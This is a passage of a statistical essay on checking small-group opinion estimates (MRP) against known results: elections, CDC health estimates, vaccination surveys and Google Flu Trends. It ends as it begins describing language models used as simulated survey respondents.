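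Checking many groups together works better. For each group, the analyst predicts opinion from a model fitted without that group's answers, then compares the prediction with the direct estimate. The average squared gap includes both the model's error and the direct estimates' sampling error. The analyst can calculate the sampling error from the number of people asked and subtract it. Suppose 60 groups have 25 respondents each and opinion is fairly evenly divided, so the sampling variance is about 100 squared percentage points. If the average squared gap is 164, the model accounts for the remaining 64, so its typical error is 8 percentage points.

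Even with 1,500 people, that figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the typical error of about 2 to 11 points. It is also an average over groups, so the error for one group could be much larger, and it can't reveal selection bias that shifts the predictions and the answers together. Still, it is the right measure of error for groups in which nobody was asked, as long as those groups resemble the 60.

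Benchmarks like Pew's can expose some of the selection bias. A developer can add a few questions with known answers to the survey, such as whether people voted, and run the same kind of model on them. If the model's estimate of a minority's turnout is badly off, its estimates of that group's opinions about chatbots are suspect too. An accurate turnout estimate is weaker evidence that the opinion estimates are right. In Buttice and Highton's study, the same predictors that worked well for abortion and gay rights often did poorly on other issues, and the traits that explain turnout may have little to do with opinions about AI.

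Buttice and Highton tried to measure the strength of predictors from the survey itself and found the results too unreliable, because much of the apparent difference between states in small samples is noise that no predictor could explain. They recommend instead a written argument for why the chosen predictors should track the opinion being estimated. For a question about how a chatbot portrays surgeons and judges, attitudes to gender roles would be a plausible predictor, but censuses don't record them. Refitting the model with other reasonable predictors shows how much the estimate depends on that argument. If refitting moves a minority's estimate from 37% to 46%, a rule with a 40% threshold shouldn't rely on it.

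Common sense is the last check. It caught the error in the Utah estimate because anyone familiar with American politics knows roughly where Utah stands on abortion. Few people know even roughly what a small minority thinks about chatbots, so an estimate that looks odd to an outsider may be correct.

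## Elections as a test with a known answer

An election tests hundreds of estimates at once. A pollster publishes an estimate for every district before the vote, and officials then count the ballots. The count includes voters who would never answer a survey, whom the large-survey tests in the previous section had to leave out.

But an election can only check estimates of how the people who turned out voted on one day. Apart from the occasional referendum, nobody counts a whole population's views on policy, and no electorate has voted on how a chatbot should portray surgeons and judges. Ballots are also secret, so officials can report results by place but not by age, ethnicity or religion. An election therefore can't directly check the estimate for a minority whose members live all over the country.

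Votes are probably easier to predict than opinions about AI, because many people vote for the same party each time and past results exist for every district. As with the turnout benchmark in the previous section, failing to predict votes is therefore more informative than succeeding.

### Early successes

In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, 345,858 people answered voting questions on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, used MRP to correct this skewed sample, which was 93% male and 65% under 30, while the electorate was 47% male and 19% under 30. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama. After the adjustment, the day-before estimate of Obama's vote share was 0.6 points off, and the average error across the 50 states and Washington, DC,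 was 2.5 points.

Respondents to the Xbox polls also gave their party, ideology and 2008 vote, which predict a person's vote very well. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues divided the electorate into 176,256 cells that included these traits, and took the size of each cell from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. The sample also had many people from the groups it under-represented. Only 7% of respondents were women, for example, but that was about 24,000 people.

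Lauderdale, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *Model-Based Pre-Election Polling for National and Sub-National Outcomes*, point out that the Xbox polls averaged about 15,000 interviews per state, so the model could estimate each state with little information from the others. The Xbox study is good evidence that MRP can correct an unrepresentative sample when the survey records the right traits, but weak evidence about how MRP performs for a group with twelve respondents.

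Lauderdale and colleagues took on a harder case, the 2017 British general election, in which each of 650 constituencies elected the candidate with the most votes to parliament. Polling 1,000 people in every constituency would take 650,000 interviews. Working with the polling company YouGov, they used MRP to estimate the vote in the 632 constituencies outside Northern Ireland from a far smaller sample. Their estimate of the Conservatives' national lead over Labour was off by 0.9 points. They also correctly predicted that Labour would win Kensington and Canterbury, which the Conservatives had held for decades.

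The same team had published estimates for two votes in 2016. In the referendum on leaving the European Union, its estimates for local areas correlated at 0.92 with the results, although there was no comparable vote to learn from. In the US presidential election, its estimate of the national margin was off by only 1.7 points, but the model indicated a narrow victory for Hillary Clinton, and Donald Trump won. Lauderdale and colleagues concede that they may have been lucky with the national margins in three elections.

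These models depend on detailed knowledge of how people voted before. Lauderdale (2022) describes the table of 2.2 million artificial voters behind a British model for the 2019 election. Each voter had an age, education, ethnicity and constituency, as well as a vote in the 2016 referendum, the 2017 general election and the 2019 European election. *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* (Hanretty, 2024) reports that the polling company Survation's MRP model was typically off by 4.8 points for Labour's share of a constituency's vote and by 4.7 for the Conservatives'.

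### Britain in 2024

Labour won 412 seats in July 2024, with about 35% of the vote. *Election prediction models* (Rosenbaum, 2024) compared 13 sets of constituency forecasts with the results. Some were MRP models fitted to a company's own survey, while others combined polls that other companies had published. The table shows eight MRP models and three of the forecasts that combined published polls.

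| Forecast | Type | Labour seats (actual: 412) | Constituencies with the wrong winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| More in Common | MRP | 430 | 83 |
| YouGov | MRP | 431 | 53 |
| JL Partners | MRP | 442 | 91 |
| Focaldata | MRP | 444 | 80 |
| Electoral Calculus | MRP | 453 | 93 |
| We Think | MRP | 465 | 134 |
| Survation | MRP | 470 | 100 |
| Savanta | MRP | 516 | 134 |
| Britain Predicts | mixed | 418 | 80 |
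| The Economist | mixed | 433 | 76 |
| Financial Times | mixed | 447 | 93 |

YouGov (2024) reports that it called 92% of constituencies correctly, the same as in 2017. Rosenbaum's count of 53 errors is consistent with this, though it rises to 58 if every constituency that YouGov rated as a tie counts as an error. Many of the correct calls were easy, since all 13 forecasts had the right winner in about 61% of constituencies. In the other 245, YouGov was right about 78% of the time and Survation about 59%.

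Britain Predicts came closest to Labour's seat total despite predicting the wrong winner in 80 constituencies. It predicted Labour wins in 33 seats that the party lost and defeats in 26 that it won, so these errors mostly cancelled out. A developer who checked only the national total would have chosen this forecast over YouGov's, which predicted individual constituencies more accurately.

All 13 forecasts gave Labour too many seats. Savanta's was the furthest off, perhaps partly because Savanta interviewed people mid-campaign and missed any late change. The final ordinary national polls also put Labour too high, by 4.0 points on average, and the Conservatives 2.8 points too low, according to the British Polling Council's *The Performance of the Polls in the 2024 General Election*. The Week in Polls' *How did the pollsters do at the general election?* (2024) reports that Labour's lead in the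 final polls ranged from 15 to 25 points, when the real lead was 11. Since polls that didn't use MRP had the same problem, its main cause was probably in the samples.

Survation's model estimated Labour's vote share at 40.7% and the Conservatives' at 22.5%. The actual shares were 34.7% and 24.4%, so the model overestimated Labour's lead by about eight points. Its 95% interval for Labour's seats was 439 to 500, and it assigned almost no probability to a total below 418.

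Hanretty tested two explanations with a faster approximation of the model. Changing the cutoff for counting someone as a likely voter made a negligible difference. Using only the most recent interviews would have made the Conservative estimate less accurate. Hanretty's preliminary conclusion is that Survation got the national shares wrong, and that the model's way of distributing votes among constituencies was sound.

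A comparison with uniform swing supports the second part of that conclusion. Uniform swing, the older method, adds a party's national gain or loss to its previous share in every constituency. Applied to Survation's national figures, it had a typical error of 7.6 points per party and constituency, compared with 5.6 for MRP. So MRP added information about local differences, even though it started from a bad national estimate.

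### Error shared by every district and error about one kind of voter

Hanretty then corrected the national error after the fact to separate it from the rest. This meant giving each Labour supporter in the survey a weight equal to Labour's true share divided by its forecast share, or about 0.85, and each Conservative supporter a weight of about 1.08. With these weights, the model predicted about 406 seats for Labour and 113 for the Conservatives, who won 121. The correction removed nearly all of the error in Labour's seat total.

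The correction improved the estimates for individual constituencies much less. The typical error in Labour's share fell from 8.4 points to 6.3, which is still larger than in 2019. A developer could make the same correction, see the national figure match, and still have estimates for single groups that are off by six points.

Hanretty's figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the error variance the constituencies shared. Labour's national error was 6.0 points and its typical constituency error was 8.4. The ratio of their squares suggests that about half of the mean squared error was common to all constituencies. The same calculation gives about a fifth for the Conservatives and almost nothing for the right-wing party Reform UK, whose estimated national vote share was nearly exact. The shared fraction evidently varies a lot between parties in one election, so a developer can't assume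 it is small. In the earlier example of twenty groups, the chance of a wrong majority rose from 4% to 29% when half of the error variance was shared.

The remaining errors followed a pattern related to voters' religion. Of the 13 forecasts, all but YouGov's had the Conservatives losing Harrow East, a London constituency with a large Hindu population, but the party increased its majority there. The forecasts also generally missed the success of independent candidates who appealed mainly to Muslim voters. All 13 named the wrong winner in Blackburn, Leicester South, and Dewsbury and Batley, where Survation also made some of its largest errors.

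Rosenbaum suggests that the models gave too little weight to religion, as opposed to ethnicity, when Hindu and Muslim voting patterns were diverging. The population table that Lauderdale described for 2019 included ethnicity but not religion. Suppose one ethnic category contains two religious communities of equal size, and a party's support is 30% in one and 70% in the other. A model that uses only the ethnic category can correctly estimate support in that category at 50% and still be wrong by 20 points about each community. Constituency results revealed this error because the communities are concentrated in different places, whereas the estimates would have looked accurate if the communities were evenly mixed everywhere.

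YouGov and Survation both found that their estimates were less accurate where many ethnic minority voters live. This is the closest that British elections come to testing the developer's problem. The result is discouraging, because both companies missed a change within a minority despite having tens of thousands of respondents and years of election results.

Like other partially pooled estimates, MRP estimates tend to be too high where a party is weak and too low where it is strong. YouGov and Hanretty disagree about how to treat this third pattern. YouGov used an "unwinding" algorithm, which uses past elections to estimate how widely a party's results usually vary and spreads out the estimates to match. YouGov credits it with helping to call several Conservative seats correctly. Hanretty objects that unwinding may have offset errors in the samples, and so hidden them. Once Hanretty had corrected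 Survation's national shares, the estimates for the three largest parties no longer showed the pattern. Whoever is right about 2024, unwinding requires a record of how much groups have differed in the past, which nobody has for a new question about AI.

### The American midterms of 2026

The reviews of the November 2026 US midterms cover ordinary polls, polling averages and forecasts based on them. They test the kind of survey answers that MRP models use, but not the models themselves.

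Neal Rothschild's Axios article *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (2026) compared an average of national polls with early results for the House of Representatives. The average put Democrats ahead by 8.9 points, but they were on course to win by about 13. A week later, in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, Kellner (2026) expected a final lead of nearly 14 points, which made the error about five points. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes an average error of about three points for both 2016 and 2024, when the polls underestimated Trump.

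Whether 2026 was worse than 2016 depends on the measure. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, averaged the errors over the national House vote and individual races for the Senate, House and governor. Democrats beat their polls by 3.5 points on average, the fourth-largest miss since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. These errors are in one party's lead over the other and, as Kellner notes, a five-point error in the lead means each party's share was off by about 2.5 points.

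Errors in single states were larger. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, reported for Newsweek that the polling averages had the wrong candidate ahead in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) scored five organisations' final statewide polls in six close Senate races, all of which Democrats won. The average error ranged from 2.1 points for The New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every miss of more than five points underestimated the Democrats. A later section covers AI-simulated polls of the 2026 Senate races.

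Errors of similar size can be very different, as two of the five organisations show. In the next table, a positive figure means the poll was too favourable to the Democrat.

| Senate race | AtlasIntel | YouGov |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | +1.2 | no poll |
| Iowa | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Kansas | +1.6 | −4.4 |
| Maine | +2.9 | −1.2 |
| Ohio | +2.5 | −3.0 |
| Texas | −6.2 | −8.1 |
| Average size of error | 2.4 | 4.0 |
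| Average with signs | +0.3 | −4.0 |

AtlasIntel's errors nearly cancel across the six states, while YouGov's are all in the same direction, so averaging over more states would not have helped YouGov. Both pollsters were far too low in Texas, and The New York Times and Siena were too low there by five points. Averaging the pollsters would not have removed this shared error. If a developer fits three models to similar data and they agree about a minority, the models could likewise share an error.

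Forecasters combine such polls with other information to estimate the chance of each outcome. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists their final odds. The Economist gave Democrats a 92% to 93% chance of winning the House and about a 50% chance of winning the Senate. Two other forecasts put their chance in the Senate at about 80%. Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44. A single result can't refute a 50% probability, but that probability implies a central estimate of about 50 seats, six fewer than Democrats won. In The Economist's *Off the Charts newsletter* (2026), data editor Dan Rosenheck considers why the magazine's forecast "missed the signs of the tsunami".

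The cause of the polling error matters more to a developer than its size. If pollsters reached a representative sample of the public but misjudged who would vote, they measured opinion well, and a developer who wants everybody's opinion can ignore that mistake. If they failed to reach certain kinds of Democrats, a survey about AI might fail in the same way.

Morris argues that turnout explains most of the miss. Morris's own poll weighted all adults to match Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024. Among those who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Kamala Harris had led by 5.2 points in 2024. A large survey of actual voters found nearly the same lead, about 5 points. In that survey, 97% of Harris voters and 7% of Trump voters backed Democrats for the House, while 2% and 91% backed Republicans. These figures imply that Democrats led by about 10 points among people who had also voted in 2024. If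 the electorate had matched that of 2024, their lead in this group would have been only about 4 points. Assuming the wrong electorate could therefore account for the whole error.

This evidence comes from a pollster assessing their own poll, and it compares one survey with another. Morris acknowledges that this comparison would miss some kinds of non-response, such as Trump voters who had switched sides being reluctant to take surveys. Kellner attributes about half of the error to young voters, who moved further towards the Democrats than any other age group. That would be an error about one kind of voter, and a poll could make it even with a good estimate of turnout.

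Attempts to fix earlier errors may have contributed. After underestimating Trump three times, many pollsters weighted their samples by party or past vote. Nearly 70% of national polls did so in 2024, according to a Pew analysis that Axios cites. Such weighting can help when too few Republicans respond. But *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that Democratic supporters that year were more likely both to take surveys and to vote. Weighting that treats the surplus of Democrats purely as a fault in the sample will also remove part of a real difference in turnout.

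### Correcting estimates to match a known total

Once officials have counted the votes, analysts can adjust a model's estimates until they add up to the result. The usual method is the logit shift, for which Rosenman, McCartan and Olivella provide a theoretical justification. It adds the same number, *δ*, to the log-odds of every cell in a district:

log(*q*ⱼ / (1 − *q*ⱼ)) = log(*p*ⱼ / (1 − *p*ⱼ)) + *δ*

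Here *p*ⱼ is the original estimate for cell *j* and *q*ⱼ is the corrected one. The analyst chooses *δ* so that the population-weighted average of the *q*ⱼ equals the known total.

Suppose a district has two cells of equal size, and a model estimates support for a party at 40% in one and 70% in the other. The model's estimate for the district is then 55%, but the party gets 50%. A shift of −0.22 in log-odds lowers the cell estimates to about 35% and 65%, so their average matches the result. If the model was five points too high in both cells, both estimates are now right. But if true support was 40% and 60%, the shift has halved the error in the second cell and added a five-point error to the first, which had been correct. Calibration corrects error that the groups share, but it can make one group's estimate worse when the error was in another's.

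*Accurate Local-Level Estimation of U.S. Public Opinion* (Morris, 2026) describes an American MRP model that relies heavily on known totals. In a test, Morris calibrated the model's population table to the 2020 election and predicted the 2024 election. The typical error was 1.6 points for a state's presidential vote, and the model predicted the right winner in 386 of 393 House districts. Party and past vote were essential, because matching respondents in a large academic survey to the population on demographics and place alone left a Democratic lean of about 2.4 points.

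The model's intervals were much too narrow. They should have contained the result in 80% of states but did so in only 36%, because the calculation treated the population table as exact. Morris also chose some of the model's features by comparing versions on the same 2024 results, so the test is easier than a real forecast. In one comparison, predicting turnout from past voting worked better than relying on people's stated intentions. But four months later, Morris concluded that the turnout models that relied most on past voting had been the most wrong in the midterms.

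For an opinion that nobody has counted, analysts can borrow a correction from something that officials did count. If a survey underestimates the Democratic vote in a county, it probably also underestimates support for policies that Democrats favour. The analyst models both answers together and estimates how closely they vary from county to county, beyond what the other predictors explain. With one known total, the correction for the uncounted opinion is:

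*δ*(opinion) = *r* × (*σ*(opinion) / *σ*(vote)) × *δ*(vote)

Here *r* is the correlation between the unexplained county differences in the two answers, and each *σ* is the standard deviation of those differences. If the standard deviations are equal and the vote needs a shift of −0.22, the opinion shifts by about −0.15 when *r* is 0.7 and does not shift when *r* is zero.

Michigan's 2022 elections offered a way to test this, because voters chose a governor and decided a referendum on abortion rights on the same day. Political scientists fitted an MRP model to survey answers from 2,504 volunteers. Calibrating the model to the governor's race reduced the average county error for the referendum from 7.0 points to 2.8, and adding the result for another state office reduced it to 2.4. Abortion is a favourable case because opinion on it closely follows party lines. The method also assumes that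 the two answers are as closely related among people who didn't respond as among those who did. Survey respondents tend to be more interested in politics, so their answers may be more closely related than other people's.

Opinions about AI usually have no known total to correct estimates against, and their correlation with the vote may be weak. If it is 0.1, the method passes on only a tenth of the correction, so almost all of the original error remains. A company could count how often its users choose one style of answer over another, but that count would leave out everyone who doesn't use the product, and choosing a setting isn't quite the same as having an opinion about what the default should be.

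Vote counts are also of limited use for the developer's minority because they are totals for places. Adjusting estimates to match them shifts the estimates for everyone in a district in the same direction, whatever their ethnic group. To correct the estimates for particular groups, Morris's model also uses Pew Research Center's figures for how voters of each race, age and sex voted. Those figures come from surveys, because ballots are secret and the only way to find out how a group voted is to ask its members.

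## Health estimates checked against independent measurements

Clinics record who has diabetes and who has been vaccinated, whereas nobody records how each person voted. Researchers can therefore compare some health estimates with records that cover nearly everybody, including people who never answer surveys. Most local health figures come from models, because national surveys reach few people in any one place. Cancer is an exception because, as *Application of Spatial Methods in Rural Cancer Control Research* explains, US registries collect every diagnosed case in their area, although even a full count can be very small for a rural minority.

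Where no count exists, a larger local survey can serve as the benchmark. Srebotnjak, Mokdad and Murray (2010) argue in *A novel framework for validating and applying standardized small area measurement strategies* that cross-validation can't establish accuracy where data are sparse. Some health measures also resemble opinions, because researchers can learn about smoking or mental distress only from self-reports.

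### How the CDC estimates illness in small places

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveys more than 400,000 adults a year by telephone, using a survey designed to represent whole states. A CDC project called PLACES uses the answers to estimate health in every county, town, zip code area and census tract (roughly a neighbourhood). Its 2024 release covered 52 measures, according to *Social and Behavioral Factors Associated With Diabetes in Southern California*. An earlier version, the 500 Cities Project, covered the 500 largest US cities.

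The CDC makes these estimates with MRP. It uses a regression to predict each outcome from a person's age, sex, ethnicity and education and from the county's poverty rate, with partially pooled adjustments for the state and the county. It then applies the predictions to census counts. The model described for the 500 Cities Project had no adjustment for the neighbourhood itself, so two neighbourhoods in the same county with the same mix of residents would get the same estimate.

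### Comparisons with local surveys

In 2011, the CDC surveyed a median of only 27 people per Missouri county. The state separately asked about 400 people in almost every county the same questions. In *Validation of Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Methodology for Small Area Estimation*, Zhang, Holt and colleagues compared modelled estimates based on the CDC data with the state survey's results in all 115 counties. The correlation was 0.69 for chronic lung disease, 0.51 for diabetes and 0.40 for smoking, but only 0.28 for both obesity and lack of health insurance.

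Noise in the state survey explains little of this. With 400 respondents, a county's obesity rate has a standard error of about 2.3 points, while the surveyed rates had a standard deviation of about 5 points across counties. Correcting for that noise would raise the correlation for obesity only from 0.28 to about 0.31, or slightly more if the survey's weights added noise.

The same model did much better on health insurance across the whole country. Its estimates for 811 large counties correlated at 0.85 with a mandatory Census Bureau survey. Many of the differences between those counties are differences between states, whose uninsured shares ranged from 6% to 31%. The CDC had thousands of respondents in a typical state from which to estimate those differences. In the Missouri comparison, the model had to distinguish counties within one state. A developer who reads that a method achieved a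 correlation of 0.85 therefore needs to know which groups the researchers compared.

The model missed a large difference in smoking between two neighbouring Missouri counties, Andrew and Nodaway. Both are more than 90% white, and Nodaway has over twice Andrew's poverty rate. The model put smoking at about 24% in both, but the state survey found 25.3% in Andrew and 13.5% in Nodaway, where a local coalition had campaigned against tobacco. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the estimates to judge local health programmes, because the model largely misses their effects. An advocacy campaign inside a minority could similarly change its members' views of AI, and a model that relies on their age and education would miss the change.

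*Comparison of Methods for Estimating Prevalence of Chronic Diseases and Health Behaviors* (Wang, Holt and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on smaller areas by comparing estimates from the 500 Cities Project with a separate survey of 7,340 people in Boston. The table gives the results for 15 neighbourhoods, with the size of the median difference in percentage points.

| Outcome | Surveyed range | Modelled range | Correlation | Median difference |
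|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 3–17% | 4–13% | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| High blood pressure | 13–39% | 14–38% | 0.89 | 2.9 |
| Obesity | 10–33% | 16–31% | 0.85 | 2.2 |
| Binge drinking | 14–37% | 17–28% | 0.84 | 3.4 |
| Frequent physical distress | 5–15% | 9–14% | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| Sleeping under 7 hours | 28–49% | 36–45% | 0.66 | 2.9 |
| No leisure-time exercise | 10–35% | 21–27% | 0.62 | 4.8 |
| Asthma | 6–19% | 10–13% | 0.33 | 3.3 |
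| Frequent mental distress | 5–14% | 11–15% | 0.31 | 2.6 |
| Smoking | 13–25% | 16–21% | 0.30 | 4.3 |

Boston lies in a single county, so the modelled figures for its neighbourhoods differ only because their residents differ in age, sex, ethnicity and education. These differences are enough to estimate diabetes and high blood pressure, which depend heavily on age, but not smoking, asthma or mental distress. Opinions about chatbots are probably closer to the second group, since nothing in a census predicts them as well as age predicts blood pressure.

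The median difference for mental distress, 2.6 points, is also a large relative error, because only about 10% of Bostonians reported frequent distress. The model estimated 13.5% for the city, almost a third too high. Its lowest neighbourhood estimate was above the survey median, so most of the error was shared across neighbourhoods.

The model's uncertainty intervals did not reflect such errors. The model estimated obesity in Boston at 22.0%, with a 95% interval from 21.9% to 22.1%, while the local survey found 19.9%, with an interval from 18.6% to 21.3%. The model's interval is narrow because it is based on almost half a million answers, but nearly all of them came from people outside Boston.

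Leaving out one predictor can cause a similar error. A follow-up study, *Using 3 Health Surveys to Compare Multilevel Models for Small Area Estimation* (Wang, Holt and colleagues, 2018), estimated the smoking rate in Boston with and without education in the model. With only age, sex and ethnicity, the estimate was 15.2%, and the interval was so narrow that both ends also rounded to 15.2%. Adding education raised the estimate to 18.1%, close to the 18.7% in the local survey. Even a model fitted to the Boston survey's own respondents gave 15.9% without education and 18.5% with it. Graduates smoke less and tend to answer surveys more, so leaving out education probably biased the estimates.

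### High correlations and compressed differences

Correlation measures whether two sets of figures rise and fall together, regardless of their scale. Suppose three neighbourhoods have true rates of 10%, 25% and 40%, and a model estimates 20%, 25% and 30%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although two estimates are off by 10 points. Partial pooling and weak predictors can compress estimates in this way without changing their order.

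In Boston, for example, modelled and surveyed rates of binge drinking had a correlation of 0.84 across neighbourhoods, but the surveyed rates had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, judging by their quartiles, and the modelled rates about 5. Sampling error exaggerates the differences between places in a survey, but it was only about 2 points for a neighbourhood with the average number of respondents, so it explains little of the difference in spread.

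Whether this compression matters depends on how the estimates are used. A health department that wants to visit the neighbourhoods with the most binge drinking could rely on the model's ranking. But if it acted wherever the rate exceeded 30%, about a quarter of the neighbourhoods would qualify under the survey's estimates and none under the model's. Compressed estimates cause the same problem for the 40% veto rule described earlier.

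Modelling does not always compress the range of estimates. For high blood pressure, the modelled range was almost as wide as the surveyed one, because the census counts captured most of what made neighbourhoods differ.

### Medical records in Minnesota

Like the large-survey tests described earlier, these comparisons can't detect selection bias, because the Missouri and Boston surveys reached people by telephone, as the CDC's did. *Population Estimates and Hypertension and Diabetes Prevalence* (Winkelman, Bergmann and colleagues, 2026) instead compared PLACES with the records of Minnesota's 11 largest health systems, whose patient count over three years equaled 92% of the state's population. The CDC's survey reaches about five people per census tract a year.

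The statewide figures were close. Diabetes prevalence among adults was 9.9% in PLACES and 9.5% in the records, and high blood pressure was 29.9% and 32.2%. Agreement was weaker across the 1,500 tracts. The records were within 10% of the PLACES estimate in about two fifths of tracts, and within 25% in about four fifths. These are relative differences, so if the PLACES estimate for high blood pressure in a tract is 30%, anything from 22.5% to 37.5% counts as within 25%. The records also tended to be higher than PLACES where illness was common, as would happen if the PLACES estimates were compressed.

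Among otherwise similar tracts, those where the Black share of residents was 10 percentage points higher had a rate of high blood pressure 0.7 points higher in PLACES but 1 point lower in the records. The two sources also showed opposite associations for the share of American Indian and Alaska Native residents. PLACES may be applying a national pattern to minorities in Minnesota who don't fit it. An opinion model could make the same mistake with a minority whose members in one region differ from those elsewhere.

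The health records could be wrong instead. They cover only people who seek care, and people with less access to a doctor are less likely to have a diagnosis. The health systems counted 117 Black patients for every 100 Black residents in the census, but only 68 American Indian and Alaska Native patients per 100. Winkelman and colleagues do not claim to know which source is more accurate.

*Association Between Observed Climate Change and Cardiovascular Disease in the United States* says that nobody had validated the tract estimates nationwide by April 2026 because the necessary data don't exist. The study still used the estimates for 72,337 tracts. It cites smaller studies that found high correlations with medical records, but a high correlation doesn't rule out compression.

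### Vaccination surveys with hundreds of thousands of respondents

In 2021, two very large surveys asked Americans whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Facebook and the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University collaborated on one, which recruited Facebook users. The other was the Census Bureau's Household Pulse. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared both surveys, and a much smaller online poll by Axios and Ipsos, with the official count of vaccinations that states reported to the CDC.

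| Survey | Responses per round | Error in mid-May 2021 | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | 17 points | 9 people |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 points | 13 people |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | 4.2 points | about 140 people |

The Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that the Facebook survey put vaccination at 70% of adults when the official figure was 53%. The last column of the table gives the effective sample size, which is the variance of a single answer, 53 × 47, divided by the squared error. Bradley and colleagues also put the Facebook survey's effective sample size below 10 in April. The survey's 95% interval was only about 0.2 points either side of its estimate. The official count has its own delays and gaps, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey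 was still 14 to 20 points too high.

Bradley and colleagues explain the errors with the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's formula, given earlier, for the error of a simple survey average. They interpret its three terms as data quality (the correlation *ρ* between answering and being vaccinated), data scarcity (the square root) and the difficulty of the problem (*σ*, which is greatest when the population is evenly split). About 250,000 of 255 million adults answered the Facebook survey, so the square root is about 32, and *σ* is about 0.5. If we ignore the survey's weights, an error of 0.17 implies a correlation of only about 0.01. In a random sample, the correlation would typically be about 0.00006.

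Even a correlation of 0.01 produces as much error as if vaccinated people were about twice as likely as others to end up in the sample. Inviting more Facebook users would have left the estimate at 70% if that ratio had stayed the same.

The error came mainly from who answered the surveys. The Facebook survey weighted its respondents by age and sex but not by education or ethnicity, and people without a degree were under-represented by almost 20 points. Better weighting, or MRP with the same traits, would have removed only part of the error, since Household Pulse weighted by education and ethnicity and was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues suspect that Household Pulse had too few rural residents and too few people from the political groups that avoided the vaccine. Careful recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. When they reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos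 poll using only age and sex, it was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Axios–Ipsos recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to those without internet access.

Small polls can also be inaccurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys missed the official figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that, in India, a survey recruited through Facebook had an average error of 37 points, while a designed survey about a tenth of its size had an average error of 14 points.

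The American errors also grew over time, from a few points in January to 17 in May. When vaccines were scarce, eligibility largely determined who was vaccinated. Later, vaccination became a personal choice, and the people who chose it may also have been more willing to answer surveys. The correlation between vaccination and answering can therefore rise even if nobody's willingness to answer changes. German surveys show a similar pattern. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 of them with official vaccination rates among people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 2.6 points for the eight earliest surveys and 9.8 for all 34, most of which were too high.

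Opinion estimates are at least as vulnerable to this kind of error as health estimates. Attitudes to AI may become more closely tied to people's politics or trust in institutions, and a survey method that worked one year could then fail the next.

The two surveys also asked unvaccinated people whether they were willing to get vaccinated, which is closer to an opinion than vaccination status is. In late March, the Facebook survey's state estimates of willingness were on average 8.5 points below Household Pulse's. Nobody can say which survey was more accurate, because no official count of willingness exists. The errors in the surveys' vaccination estimates could be measured only because there was an official count of vaccinations.

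Comparisons between states were partly usable by May. Agreement between each survey's ranking of the states and the official ranking rose from about 0.3 in March to between 0.7 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The surveys still overstated vaccination by at least as much as before, so an error shared across states had left their order largely intact. A developer could have used the survey estimates to compare groups, but not to decide whether a group had passed a threshold.

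### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels without asking anyone a question. The CDC collects data from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers on the share of visits for flu-like illness, but publishes them about a week later. Google's engineers analysed 50 million search queries and selected 45 whose frequency had closely followed the CDC's figures, according to *Psychological AI*. The model then used current searches to estimate how much flu there was.

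Google Flu Trends underestimated flu at some times and overestimated it at others. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that it missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009 and put the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late. After missing the 2009 wave, Google increased the number of search variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and in February 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Google revised the model twice more and ended the service in 2015.

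The original model was partly at fault. With 50 million candidate searches and little more than 1,000 past flu figures to match, some searches were bound to fit by coincidence. Some searches about high school basketball, for example, followed the flu closely because both peak in winter. The engineers removed such terms by hand, but the rest still partly tracked the season, so the model failed when swine flu arrived in spring.

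The other main problem was that Google's search service changed over time. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably led healthy people to make more flu-related searches. News coverage may have added to the error in the severe winter of 2012–13, but it can't explain two years of overestimates.

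The searches did contain useful information. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found that the mean squared error in 2012–13 was more than ten times as large as in any of the other five seasons they studied. They corrected each week's estimate with a model that also used the CDC's figures from the three previous weeks, which reduced the error by 44% overall and 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own provisional figures, which were based on incomplete reports.

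Drift of this kind is less of a threat when a developer fits an MRP model to a new survey, because this estimates the links between traits and opinions afresh. A developer who reuses last year's model, or infers preferences from how people use a chatbot, assumes that those links have stayed the same. Moving a setting to a more prominent place in the menu, for example, will lead more people to choose it even if nobody's opinion has changed. Google could use new CDC figures every week to detect the drift, but the developer has nothing comparable without asking people again.

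## Language models as simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer as a described person. It can produce an answer for any group to any question, including questions that no member of the group has ever answered. To use the method on the question about surgeons and judges, the developer would follow four steps:

1. *Profile.* Describe a person, for example a woman of 45 without a degree who lives in a certain region and belongs to the minority.
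2. *Question.* Add the survey question and its answer options, with an instruction to answer as this person would.
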